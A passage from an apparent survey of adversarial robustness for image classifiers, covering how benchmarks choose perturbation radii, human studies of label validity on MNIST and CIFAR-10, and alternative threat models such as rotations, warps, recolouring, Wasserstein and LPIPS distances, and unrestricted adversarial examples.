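At a radius of 0.3, the model that scored best on the usual test never matched the labels people gave the changed digits. The undefended model, which fails the usual test completely, matched them a third of the time. These figures come from only 21 digits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so small differences between models mean little, but every defended model in the study did worse than the undefended one.

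The clearest case is the certified digit classifier, whose proof covers 87% of test images at a limit of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the 100 digits the program altered, although people gave 37% of them a different label. Always repeating the original label would have matched people's labels on about 63% of these digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The certified classifier did no better, matching them on 60% (63% in the paper's results section) and 12%.

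Choosing a smaller radius reduces excessive invariance but does not eliminate it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the changed digits fell as the training radius grew. Even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model. Robustness stopped near the training radius, with a model trained at 0.3 scoring 92% at that limit and 7% at 0.4. Excessive invariance extended further, and a model trained at 0.2 was already too invariant to changes of 0.3 and above. Borji describes it as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to much larger ones that leave the model's answer unchanged.

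Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are centred and upright, which makes the number of bright pixels a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects this clue, so a model can rely on it and look accurate and robust. In handwriting generally, the clue is presumably almost useless. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training attacks, models agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

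Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried putting the changed digits into the training data. They found the attack program's own labels unreliable, so ten people relabelled 500 of its images, and the most common answer became the label. Their results on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits show the same trade-off:

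| Training | Unmodified digits | Ordinary attack, ε = 0.3 | Handmade digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with the relabelled digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on relabelled digits recovered more than half of the lost agreement with people, but lowered performance against the ordinary attack by ten points. This method gives a better compromise between the two without removing the conflict, and it needs human labels for every added image.

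### Photographs at the standard radius

MNIST radii are unusually large, and a defender of the CIFAR-10 benchmark could reply that 8/255 is far too small to turn one object into another. Addepalli and colleagues took this view in 2022, treating every change within 8/255 as imperceptible and placing label changes at 16/255 and above. Tramèr and colleagues also looked for label changes at larger radii, citing a cat that looked like a print on a shower curtain at 16/255. Sharif and colleagues had also found label changes in CIFAR-10 photographs, but at about three times the standard limit.

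Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether labels survive at the standard limit. Their best model classified 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629.

Under the study's lenient validity rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, so the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, while the rest showed nothing clear.

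If the invalid images leave the benchmark, the model's score changes as follows:

- **All images:** 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71%.
- **Valid images only:** 7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

To estimate a human score, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all 7,371 images the model got right. Of the 2,629 images the model got wrong, the average person got about 1,675 right, which brings the total to 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. On valid images only, the estimate is 96.46%.

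The correction raises both scores by about six points, so the gap between the model and people stays at about 17 points. Nobody should expect 100% on this benchmark because some images are invalid, but those images don't explain why the model does worse than people. The model still failed on 1,902 valid images, about a fifth of the test set.

A second line of evidence puts the ceiling near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of hundreds of training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data. The curves level off there even with unlimited computing. The agreement is encouraging, but the prediction extrapolates from models that scored at most about 74%.

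### How far to trust the one-in-ten estimate

All three people belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 and may have known the study's aims. GPT-4 was a weak fourth rater, labeling 44.12% of the attacked images correctly, while the three people averaged about 64%. The validity rule is lenient, though, because it accepts an image if one person is confident of the label, even if the other three raters saw something else.

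Nobody checked the assumption that people would correctly label the 7,371 images counted as successes for the model. Every 1% of these images that people would get wrong lowers the human estimate by about 0.74 points. Some of the images may also have changed class while the model still predicted the original label. The benchmark counts such cases as successes, but they are the same kind of over-invariant error that Tramèr and colleagues found in digits. Showing people only the images that fooled the model can't reveal these errors.

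Difficult photographs may account for some of the 727. The model gets 93.68% of clean images right, so about 632 of its 2,629 failures were errors before any attack. The raters also made mistakes on the clean versions, with an average accuracy between 85% and 90%. A stricter count would include only images that people labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked.

Finally, the 727 images came from attacking one model. AutoAttack makes different images for each model, so another research group can't correct its own score by deleting the same 727 test photographs. The problem probably gets worse as models improve. An attack can fool a weak model with noise that people ignore, but it has to alter shapes to fool a model that relies on the same shapes as people do.

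*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports two cases of this kind on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attacks stayed within 8/255 and changed a model's answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed the two images at a lecture, the audience also chose "road" and "mountain". This fits the larger study, but it is weak evidence because there were only two images, the audience had a short list of answers, and Fort helped design the defence under attack.

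### The current records

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also lists it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scores higher on AutoAttack (75.28%), but a stronger attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the best known attack. By that measure, the record has not changed since 2024.

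The leading CIFAR-100 model scores 42.66% at 8/255 on RobustBench. For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel reports that the top model scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on unmodified images. Neither benchmark has a published correction for invalid images like the one for CIFAR-10, so nobody knows what a person would score on them.

### Why separated classes don't settle the matter

A well-known measurement by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, seems to contradict all this. For four datasets, the table shows the smallest l-infinity distance they found between two training images of different classes, and between a test image and a training image of another class.

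| Dataset | Test to training | Training to training | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |

The SVHN row leaves out three faulty examples, including a duplicate with two different labels. In every row the distance is more than 2ε, so the balls around images of different classes never overlap.

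Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust up to a radius of r. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. If x′ lies within r of a cat photograph, it is at least 2r − r = r from every truck photograph, so the cat photograph is at least as close. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on the datasets they studied, and that the conflict seen in practice comes from current training methods.

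The theorem is correct, but it concerns distances between the images in a class as the researchers define it. In practice they measured photographs that someone had collected, and Yang and colleagues themselves say that the results don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the wider distribution. ε*(x) is the distance to the nearest image of another class among *all* possible images, including those that only an attacker would make. Since the dataset's images are among the possible ones,

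ε*(x) ≤ distance from x to the nearest dataset image of another class.

The measured separation is therefore an upper limit on ε*(x), but choosing a safe radius requires a lower limit. The same classifier would also fail the test of Tramèr and colleagues. If an attacker turned a 3 into a 5 with a change smaller than r, the original 3 would still be the nearest stored image, so the classifier would label the changed image "3".

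Every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 in l-infinity distance from every training digit of another class, yet people read 21% of digits differently after changes of 0.3. The l-infinity distance between two images is the difference at the pixel where they differ most. Two digits drawn in slightly different places nearly always have a pixel that is ink in one and paper in the other, so the distance between them is large even when a modest change to many pixels would change what people read.

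The separation figure can still prove that a radius is too large. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them lies within d/2 of both. It can't have both labels, so at a radius of d/2 or more, at least one of the two balls contains an image that doesn't share its center's label. For the closest pair of MNIST training images from different classes, d/2 is about 0.37, so a radius of 0.4 fails this test, and no human raters are needed to show it. For CIFAR-10, d/2 is 0.106, or about 27/255, so the standard radius of 8/255 passes, though this doesn't prove that every image within that radius keeps its label.

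Two other papers give further reasons against basing the radius on class separation. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can lie closer to another class than to other members of its own. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a radius from the separation and found that CIFAR-10 models reached their best overall accuracy when trained at less than a fifth of that radius.

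### Auditing a benchmark's radius

The following procedure combines the stronger parts of these studies to test whether images inside the ball keep their labels. Finding acceptable images that the ball leaves out requires a separate search.

1. **Fix the rules first.** Decide who the raters are, what share of them must agree, and how many changed labels the benchmark can tolerate. Count three outcomes separately: original label kept, new label agreed, and no agreed label.
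2. **Run the halfway test.** Find the smallest distance between dataset images of different classes, after removing duplicates and labelling errors. If ε is at least half of it, the radius is too large and the audit can stop.
3. **Sample the originals at random.** Add a separate group of images that seem easy to change, such as those with small objects or low contrast, which Addepalli and colleagues link to label changes. Report the two groups separately, because only the random one can estimate a rate for the whole benchmark.
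4. **Make altered images in several ways.** Attack the most robust models available, blend originals towards images of other classes, and have someone edit a few dozen by hand. Keep the images that the models withstood as well as those that fooled them. Include random noise of the same size as a control.
5. **Measure the perturbations again.** Compare each saved image with its original, using separate code. Fort found that a published attack with a limit of 8/255 had restarted each round from the already altered image, so that changes could add up to 160/255 over 20 rounds.
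6. **Collect the labels.** Use a panel with a "no valid label" option and no time limit, and have other people label the clean versions. Reznik and colleagues gave each new participant the images with the fewest judgements so far, which produced exactly ten per image. They also settled their rule for excluding careless participants in a pilot, before collecting the main data.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** If none of 300 randomly chosen images changes label, the true rate for that way of altering them could still be about 1%. With 21 changes out of 100, it could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. If handmade images change far more often than automated ones, treat the automated rate as a lower limit.
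8. **Repeat at smaller radii.** Give the largest tested radius that stays within the tolerance, and the results for the radii on either side of it.
9. **Score the models again.** Where people agree on a new label, count the model as right only if it gives that label. Leave out images with no agreed label, and give the human score on the same images beside the model's.

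## Replacing the norm with perceptual distances and transformations

Because a norm ball may have no satisfactory radius, researchers have tried other rules for deciding which images belong to the input set. Some rules permit particular transformations of the original image, such as rotating or recolouring it. Others, like a norm ball, limit the distance from the original, but measure it in a way meant to match human perception.

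### Rotations and shifts

Three numbers describe a rotation followed by a shift: an angle θ and the distances δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. The table shows how often standard networks still gave the right label.

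| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Every point on a grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search usually finds the most damaging pixel perturbations, but here it did worse than ten random tries. The network's loss rises and falls many times as the rotation angle changes, so gradient search gets stuck at a local maximum. A study that relied on gradients would have reported a robust accuracy of 62.7% for a CIFAR-10 network whose actual robust accuracy is at most 2.8%.

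Because there are only three parameters, an attacker can try every point on a grid, but a network that withstands them all may still be unsafe. The grid's angles are 2° apart, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network are scattered, so one could lie between two grid points.

Robustness in a norm ball did not carry over to these transformations. An MNIST network trained on l-infinity attacks had 1.2% accuracy on the grid, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. Training on the worst of ten random transformations worked much better, especially when the network also classified several randomly transformed copies of each input and took the most common answer. Together, the two methods raised grid accuracy to 98% for MNIST, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for ImageNet.

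Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, which might explain some errors. To check this, the researchers put the pictures on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost. The grid search still reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on such pictures to 6.6%.

This input set suits studies of recognition but not of stealthy attacks, since 30° is about eight times the smallest rotation people notice. Most objects keep their label when tilted this far, but a direction arrow or the needle on a gauge may not. The set is also very incomplete, because it excludes an image with only one pixel changed.

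### Small warps

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move by its own amount, including fractions of a pixel. To keep the result smooth, their attack minimises

attack loss + τ × (sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels' movements),

where the attack loss is low when the network gives the wrong label and τ sets the importance of smoothness. Neighbouring pixels then tend to move together, and the picture bends slightly without becoming noisy.

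The warps fooled CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on 30% to 49% of images, compared with about 5% to 23% for two pixel attacks. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet-style pictures, one original and one warped, side by side for two seconds. People chose the warped picture as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had made those pictures to fool an ImageNet network, so the result doesn't show how realistic people would find the warps that fooled the defended CIFAR-10 networks.

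The formula also doesn't define an input set, because it penalises uneven movement without setting a maximum. If every pixel moves the same distance in the same direction, the differences between neighbours are all zero, so the penalty is zero even when the shift carries the object out of the frame. A benchmark based on warps needs firm limits on both how far pixels move and how unevenly they move.

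### Recolouring

A norm ball lets an attacker change two identical red pixels in different ways. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) rules this out by applying one function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. This mostly preserves outlines and shading, which allows larger changes than a norm ball would.

They limited the change in each red, green and blue value to 0.1, or about 25/255. They also tried CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances roughly match equal perceived differences, and limited the change in each of its three rescaled values to 0.06. The attack also used a penalty to encourage similar colours to change in similar ways, but did not strictly require this.

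Recolouring images in the CIELUV colour space reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. A network trained on images converted to black and white still fell to 4.1%. Training on recoloured images raised accuracy under recolouring to 45.8%, but training on ordinary l-infinity attacks raised it to 50.6%. Unlike rotation, recolouring changes pixel values without moving the image's content, which may be why training on l-infinity attacks helps.

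A single limit on colour change does not account for what the picture shows. A modest change of hue may look natural on a painted wall but wrong on a person's face. *ColorFool* (2019) describes an attack that keeps certain kinds of object within natural colour ranges, protects the colours of regions such as people, and leaves lightness unchanged. This allows bigger changes where viewers will accept them, but the attack must first identify the objects, and any mistake in doing so changes the set of allowed inputs.

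### Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* treats an image as piles of brightness and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, first scale each image so that its brightness adds up to 1, then define

d(x, x′) = min over Π of Σ Π(i, j) · C(i, j).

Here Π(i, j) is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C(i, j) is the distance between those pixels. The plan Π must use up all the brightness in x and produce exactly x′. For example, moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten pixels, gives a distance of 0.1.

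At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training on the same kind of attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%. Wong and colleagues present the distance as a natural way to cover shifts and rotations, but a radius of 0.1 is too small for that. Moving a whole object one pixel on a black background is a distance of exactly 1, because all of the brightness moves one pixel.

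A larger radius may include images whose correct label has changed. Suppose that moving 10% of the ink in a handwritten 3 an average of five pixels turns it into a 5. A radius of 10% × 5 = 0.5 would include that change. In the MNIST experiments, the attack fooled a standard network half the time at a radius of 0.5, and the researchers allowed radii up to 2. Human readers need to check images within those radii, as with any norm ball.

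Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a simpler flaw in the definition. It rescales brightness, so an image and a dimmed copy of it are at distance 0. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the Wasserstein-trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test set. The definition would even allow dividing the pixel values by 1,000, which an ordinary image file would store as solid black. Hu and colleagues therefore require the altered image to have the same total brightness as the original and to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

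Searching within a Wasserstein ball also takes a lot of computation. To move an image back inside the ball, an attack must solve an optimisation problem with a variable for every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues made this practical by approximating the solution and letting brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximation stops well inside the permitted radius, which makes the attack much weaker than it could be. Hu and colleagues used different search steps and reduced the trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20% at a radius where the original attack had left it at 82%.

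Proofs are harder still. Many certification methods compute the range of values each pixel can take and track those ranges through the network. In an evenly lit CIFAR-10 image, one pixel holds about 1/1,024 of the brightness in its colour channel. Spreading that brightness over the neighbouring pixels adds about 0.001 to the distance, a hundredth of the radius. Any one pixel can therefore go black or become much brighter well within the radius. The ranges don't reflect that the pixels can't all change this much at once, so the resulting guarantee is useless.

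### Structural similarity and the face swap

Sharif and colleagues tested structural similarity (SSIM), the score that guided image generation in the naming study, as a replacement for the norms they had criticised. SSIM is 1 for identical images. A portrait with another person's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original, while the same portrait with only random noise added scored 0.87. The rotated CIFAR-10 horse that a network had labelled "truck" scored 0.36.

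No threshold handles all of these cases correctly. A limit of 0.9 accepts the face swap, which shows the wrong person, and rejects a noisy picture of the right person. Lowering the limit to 0.35 admits the horse but still accepts the face swap. The swap leaves most of the picture's local structure unchanged, but the small part it changes is enough to ruin a face-recognition test.

### Using a network to measure distance

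Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, measures how differently a neural network responds to two images. The network needn't be the one under attack. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, gives the calculation as follows:

1. Run each image through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each chosen layer passes on. A layer has a grid of locations, with a list of numbers at each one.
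2. Rescale the list at every location to length 1. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8). This keeps the pattern of the response but discards its strength.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of locations, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between the lists for the two images:

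d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original LPIPS weighted the activations using a dataset of human judgements, but this version leaves the weights out. It mainly uses AlexNet and takes activations from five layers. Those activations are never negative, so two rescaled lists can differ by at most √2 in each layer, and the largest possible distance is √(5 × 2), or about 3.2.

The *neural perceptual threat model* permits every image x′ whose perceptual distance d(x, x′) from the original image x is at most ε. It can include noise, warps and recolouring under one limit, unlike a list of transformations.

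The researchers tested whether LPIPS matches what people see by showing online participants an ImageNet photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them. Participants said whether the images were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

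| Attack | Medium limit | Answered "different" | Large limit | Answered "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 8/255 | 39% |
| Warps | 0.05 | 17% | 0.1 | 37% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 0.12 | 75% |
| LPIPS, projected gradient search | 0.5 | 9% | 1 | 25% |
| LPIPS, Lagrangian search | 0.5 | 27% | 1 | 45% |

Recolouring at the limit of 0.06 used in the 2019 experiments is about as visible as an l-infinity change of 8/255.

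The correlation between LPIPS distance and the share of "different" answers was 0.94 with AlexNet, much higher than for the l2 norm. But each data point is an average for one attack at one strength. The correlation therefore shows that LPIPS can rank whole attacks by visibility, but not that it can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph, which a benchmark requires for every image.

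The attacks in the last two rows of the table had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, yet people noticed the stronger attack's changes in more than a quarter of pairs, three times as often as the weaker attack's. The weaker attack may have stopped short of the limit, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, the stronger attack is the better guide to what the set contains.

### Training on the perceptual set

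The same researchers trained networks on LPIPS attacks and tested them on attacks not used in training. In the CIFAR-10 results below, "all four" is the share of images on which a network withstood all four preceding attacks. The last column shows results for the Lagrangian LPIPS attack with a limit of 0.5.

| Training | Unmodified | l-infinity | l2 | Warps | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
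| l-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks at each step | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, measured by the network in training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| LPIPS, measured by AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, LPIPS training scored 32.5% against five unseen attacks together, compared with 12.3% for l2 training. It also helped slightly with ordinary blur, bad weather and digital distortion. This is good evidence that a broad set protects against attacks the designers didn't train on.

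Part of the gain comes from training on a larger set of perturbations, rather than from using a perceptual distance to define that set. The AlexNet version in the table used an LPIPS limit of 1 in training. Reducing the limit to 0.7 lowered its score against all four attacks from 27.8% to 16.7%, below that of the network trained directly on the four attacks. Doubling the limit on warps in training raised accuracy against ordinary warps from 53.9% to 76.1%, higher than LPIPS training achieved.

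The attacks were also not fully "unseen". The human study used the same families of attack, and the researchers chose AlexNet because it best fitted the study's results. A stricter test would fix the distance first and then try attacks that had not influenced that choice.

LPIPS training improved results on narrower attacks, but it did not make networks robust on the perceptual set, the set it was designed for. Under the Lagrangian attack, the trained networks had 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

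### A distance that an attacker can fool

Any distance computed from a network's activations inherits that network's mistakes, which matters most when the distance comes from the classifier being attacked. If the classifier's activations are the same for every input, every distance is 0 and the set contains all images, yet the classifier withstands every attack because its output never changes. If its activations change greatly after tiny changes to the input, the set is very small, which also makes the classifier look robust.

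The choice of network used to measure distance made a large difference. On ImageNet-100, the strongest attack that used the classifier's own distances left an LPIPS-trained network with 39.6% accuracy. With AlexNet's distances, accuracy fell to 2.4%. The researchers had doubled the limit for AlexNet because its distances run about twice as high, so the limits were roughly comparable. They use AlexNet for their main tests because comparisons between classifiers would be unfair if the distance changed with each one.

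A fixed outside network makes scores comparable, but an attacker can still exploit the network's mistakes. The study didn't include a search for the most visible changes within the limit, so its 27% figure may not be the maximum.

Searching the set also takes more work than searching a norm ball. One method approximates the best step and then moves the image back inside the limit. With the paper's slower way of moving it back, each step takes about 20 forward and 20 backward passes through a network, compared with one of each in an ordinary attack. The Lagrangian method instead maximises

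attack success − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

and raises the penalty λ if the image ends up outside the limit. Details matter here as they do for Wasserstein distance. Changing only the procedure for returning to the set lowered one network's measured accuracy from 45.2% to 28.7%.

An ordinary l2 certificate doesn't cover the set of images within an LPIPS limit. If a proof shows that a classifier's answer is constant within an l2 distance of 0.5 from an image, applying it to an LPIPS limit also requires a proof that every image within that limit is within 0.5 in l2. This is generally false, because LPIPS is designed to allow some changes that are large in l2. A direct proof would have to analyze the classifier and the network that computes LPIPS together, over all permitted images.

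### Combining sets

Every rule misses something, and Sharif and colleagues explain why combining several may not help. Accepting images that pass any one of the rules can recover good images that a single rule misses, but it also lets in every bad image that any of them admits. Requiring images to pass all of the rules can remove bad images, but it also excludes every good image that any of them rejects.

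Applying two transformations in sequence gives a larger set of inputs than the union of the sets each gives alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for brightness and pixel noise. For example, a picture might have two pixels, both with the value 0.8. One transformation can darken the whole picture by up to 10%, and the other can change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening by 10% gives (0.72, 0.72), and then adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives (0.75, 0.72). Neither transformation could produce this picture alone, because darkening would keep the pixels equal and both pixels have changed by more than 0.03.

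Attacks that combine several kinds of change are very effective. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network on recolouring, warps and l-infinity noise applied together, and its accuracy under the same combined attack was 3.6%. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining rotations with pixel noise reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. But two changes that are each acceptable alone may not be acceptable together, so a combined set needs its own test with people.

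The l2-trained ImageNet-100 network scored between 22.8% and 56.6% on the five attacks taken separately, but withstood all five on only 12.3% of images, which an average of the five scores would not show. Adding an attack can lower this joint score but never raise it, so joint scores from papers with different lists of attacks aren't directly comparable.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Rotations and shifts are a good choice for a camera that may hang crooked, with ranges based on the mounting rather than an earlier benchmark. The test should search those ranges using random sampling and a fine grid as well as gradients. Recolouring suits products that must work under different lamps or with differently painted objects, but the designer should set separate colour ranges wherever colour helps determine the label.

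Wasserstein distance makes sense when brightness spreads or moves between nearby pixels, as in some kinds of blur. Researchers who use it should keep the total brightness fixed and check that each saved image lies within the radius. SSIM is a poor way to decide which images belong in the realistic set for any task where the answer depends on a small region, such as recognizing faces or road signs.

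If an attacker must avoid notice, an LPIPS limit based on a network other than the classifier is a reasonable way to generate candidate images. People should then judge the images from the strongest available attack, because the average visibility of weaker attacks is a poor guide to the worst images in the set. For a study that needs a proof, a norm ball with a checked radius remains the practical choice.

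Testing a claim of general robustness requires attacks that the designers set aside before choosing their training method or distance. Papers should report the score for each attack, the joint score, the accuracy on unmodified images and the limits used in training. Without those limits, a reader can't tell whether a method generalises better or was simply trained on larger changes.

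## Allowing any image that people accept

Norms, transformations and perceptual distances all exclude some images that people would accept, and most of them also admit images that people would reject. Some researchers therefore use no formula at all. They let the attacker submit any image and ask people whether it is valid. An *unrestricted adversarial example* is an image that people accept and the model gets wrong, however far it is from any photograph in the dataset. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define these in terms of an oracle. Using the labelling oracle O, they are all the images x for which

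O(x) ≠ ⊥ and f(x) ≠ O(x).

This input set is sound and complete by definition, because an image is valid exactly when people accept it. It suits an attacker who can submit any non-suspicious input. But no program can search the set, so a test covers only the images that attackers think of and that people have time to judge.

### A contest with birds and bicycles

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest on these terms. Defenders would submit a model that decides whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Attackers would get the model's full code and look for a picture of a bird that the model confidently labels as a bicycle, or the reverse. They could take new photographs, edit or render images, or use an image generator (Brown and Olsson, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, 2018).

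At least three raters would judge each submitted picture. It would count only if all of them agreed on the following points:

- The picture definitely shows a bird or a bicycle, and definitely doesn't show the other.
- The largest bird or bicycle takes up at least half of the picture, and no part of it is hidden or cut off.
- The object is real or a photorealistic rendering, so paintings and toys don't count.

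A picture of a bird riding a bicycle fails this test, and so does random noise. A painting of a sparrow also fails, although people can easily recognise the bird. The organisers deliberately excluded some recognisable images to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so that no mistake on an accepted picture could be excused.

Requiring every rater to agree makes wrong acceptances rare, but attackers get many tries. If each of the three raters independently mistakes an unclear picture for a clear one 5% of the time, all three will do so about once in 8,000 pictures. A team could submit ten pictures a day, or 900 over the 90 days that a defence had to survive to win the main prize. If all 900 were unclear, the raters would have about an 11% chance of wrongly accepting at least one, and one accepted picture is enough to break a defence. The proposal therefore let defenders appeal to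 a review board. The board would also recheck every rejected picture before awarding the prize, in case the raters had rejected a valid attack.

The model could also abstain. To prevent it from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to classify 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, but it could abstain on every picture from an attacker. A defender could therefore win with a model that answers only when a picture closely resembles its training photographs. Such a model would be acceptable for a door lock that can accept a PIN instead, but much less useful in a car, which has to do something when an unusual cyclist appears on its camera.

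The contest seems never to have opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: an l-infinity attack, an l2 attack, and a grid of rotations and shifts. They knew that a defence can pass a fixed test without improving the model, and they published an example that added random noise to the input and replaced the model's confidence scores with zeros and ones. This stopped both norm-ball attacks by removing the information they use to search, but it didn't make the model any better at recognising birds.

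The contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on all three attacks, measured on the 80% of pictures where the model was most confident. A copy of the page on the software index Ecosyste.ms includes an April 2020 note from the organisers saying they are checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The last change to the code dates from September 2020.

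### Letting a generator propose images

Song and colleagues automated the attacker's side with a generative model. Their generator g turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into an image g(z, y). If the generator were ideal, its outputs over all z and y would be exactly the images that people accept, and an attacker could search them by adjusting z. The search minimises a sum of three terms:

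- The first is low when the model under attack gives the image a chosen wrong label.
- The second is low when z stays near a random starting point, which keeps the search from producing the same image every time.
- The third is low when a helper network still recognises the intended class y.

*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the helper network's approval doesn't guarantee a realistic image. To check their images, Song and colleagues showed each one to five online workers, who could answer "N/A" if it was not a legitimate image. In attacks on two certified digit classifiers, the majority gave the intended label to 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated digits overall, but to only 48.3% and 57.3% of the generated 1s. The share of invalid images therefore depends heavily on the class.

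The classifier in the 88.8% case had certificates for 94.2% of test digits, covering changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The certificates were still correct, because the generated digits weren't small changes to test digits.

Many valid images are also missing from a generator's outputs, partly because the generator learns from one dataset. One trained on MNIST is unlikely to produce a digit in chalk on a brick wall. The size of z also limits the outputs. If z contains 100 numbers, the outputs for one class form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 784, and a harmless change to one pixel will usually move an image off that surface. Song and colleagues include some of the missing images by adding a small pixel perturbation to the generator's output. They note that an ordinary norm-ball attack is then a special case, in which the "generator" looks up a test image.

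An image can also keep its label and still look fake. When Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a real one, people picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People picked out digits from an ordinary attack 92.9% of the time when that attack was strong enough to fool the same classifier about as often as the generated digits did. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a better generator, StyleGAN, to make pictures of rooms, buildings and objects. The label most workers chose was correct for 99.2% of the attacked pictures, but people judged only 71% to 74% of them real. They judged 74.7% of the generator's unattacked pictures real, so most of the shortfall came from the generator.

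Later attacks mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attributes this shift to their better image quality. As *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes, the attacker makes small changes to the model's intermediate states, and the model turns the result into a picture. Some of these attacks limit the size of these changes. The input set is then a norm ball in the model's internal space, and the change in the pixels can be large. People may not accept every picture this produces, so the set needs the same checks as a norm ball in pixel space.

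### Putting people inside the search

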